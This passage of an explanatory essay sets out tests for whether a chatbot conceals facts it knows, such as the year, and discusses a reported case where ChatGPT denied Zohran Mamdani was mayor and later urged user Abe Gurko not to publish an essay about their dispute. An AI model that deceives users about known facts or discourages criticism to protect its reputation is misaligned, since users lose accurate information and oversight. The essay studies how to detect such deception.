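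| Year given to the customer, with the instruction | Year given without the instruction | Year in the internal record, with the instruction | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2026 | 2026 | The chatbot has the right year and conceals it |
| 2024 | 2026 | 2024 | The instruction has changed what it takes the year to be |
| 2024 | 2024 | 2024 | It sincerely has the year wrong |

Even the pattern in the top row doesn't prove that the chatbot intends to mislead. It might have learned to deny that vouchers have expired the way the dog learned to whine. The tester could look into this by having the customer mention that he has a calendar in front of him. A chatbot that acts on what the customer is likely to believe should then try something else, while one that has only learned a reflex would repeat the same sentence.

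None of the users in the recorded incidents gave the chatbot a reason to deny the fact. As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, nothing else pressured these systems to say anything false. Hidden system instructions could have done so, but it is hard to see why OpenAI would want ChatGPT to deny front-page news.

ChatGPT first denied to Abe Gurko that Mamdani was mayor while it was editing an essay, before they had argued and before it had a mistake to defend. It later told him not to publish a different essay, about their argument, which could suggest that it was now trying to protect its reputation. Gurko could have tested the later denial by opening a new conversation, leaving out the argument and asking who the mayor was. If ChatGPT had still answered Eric Adams, neither the argument nor the essay about it would have been the reason for the denial.
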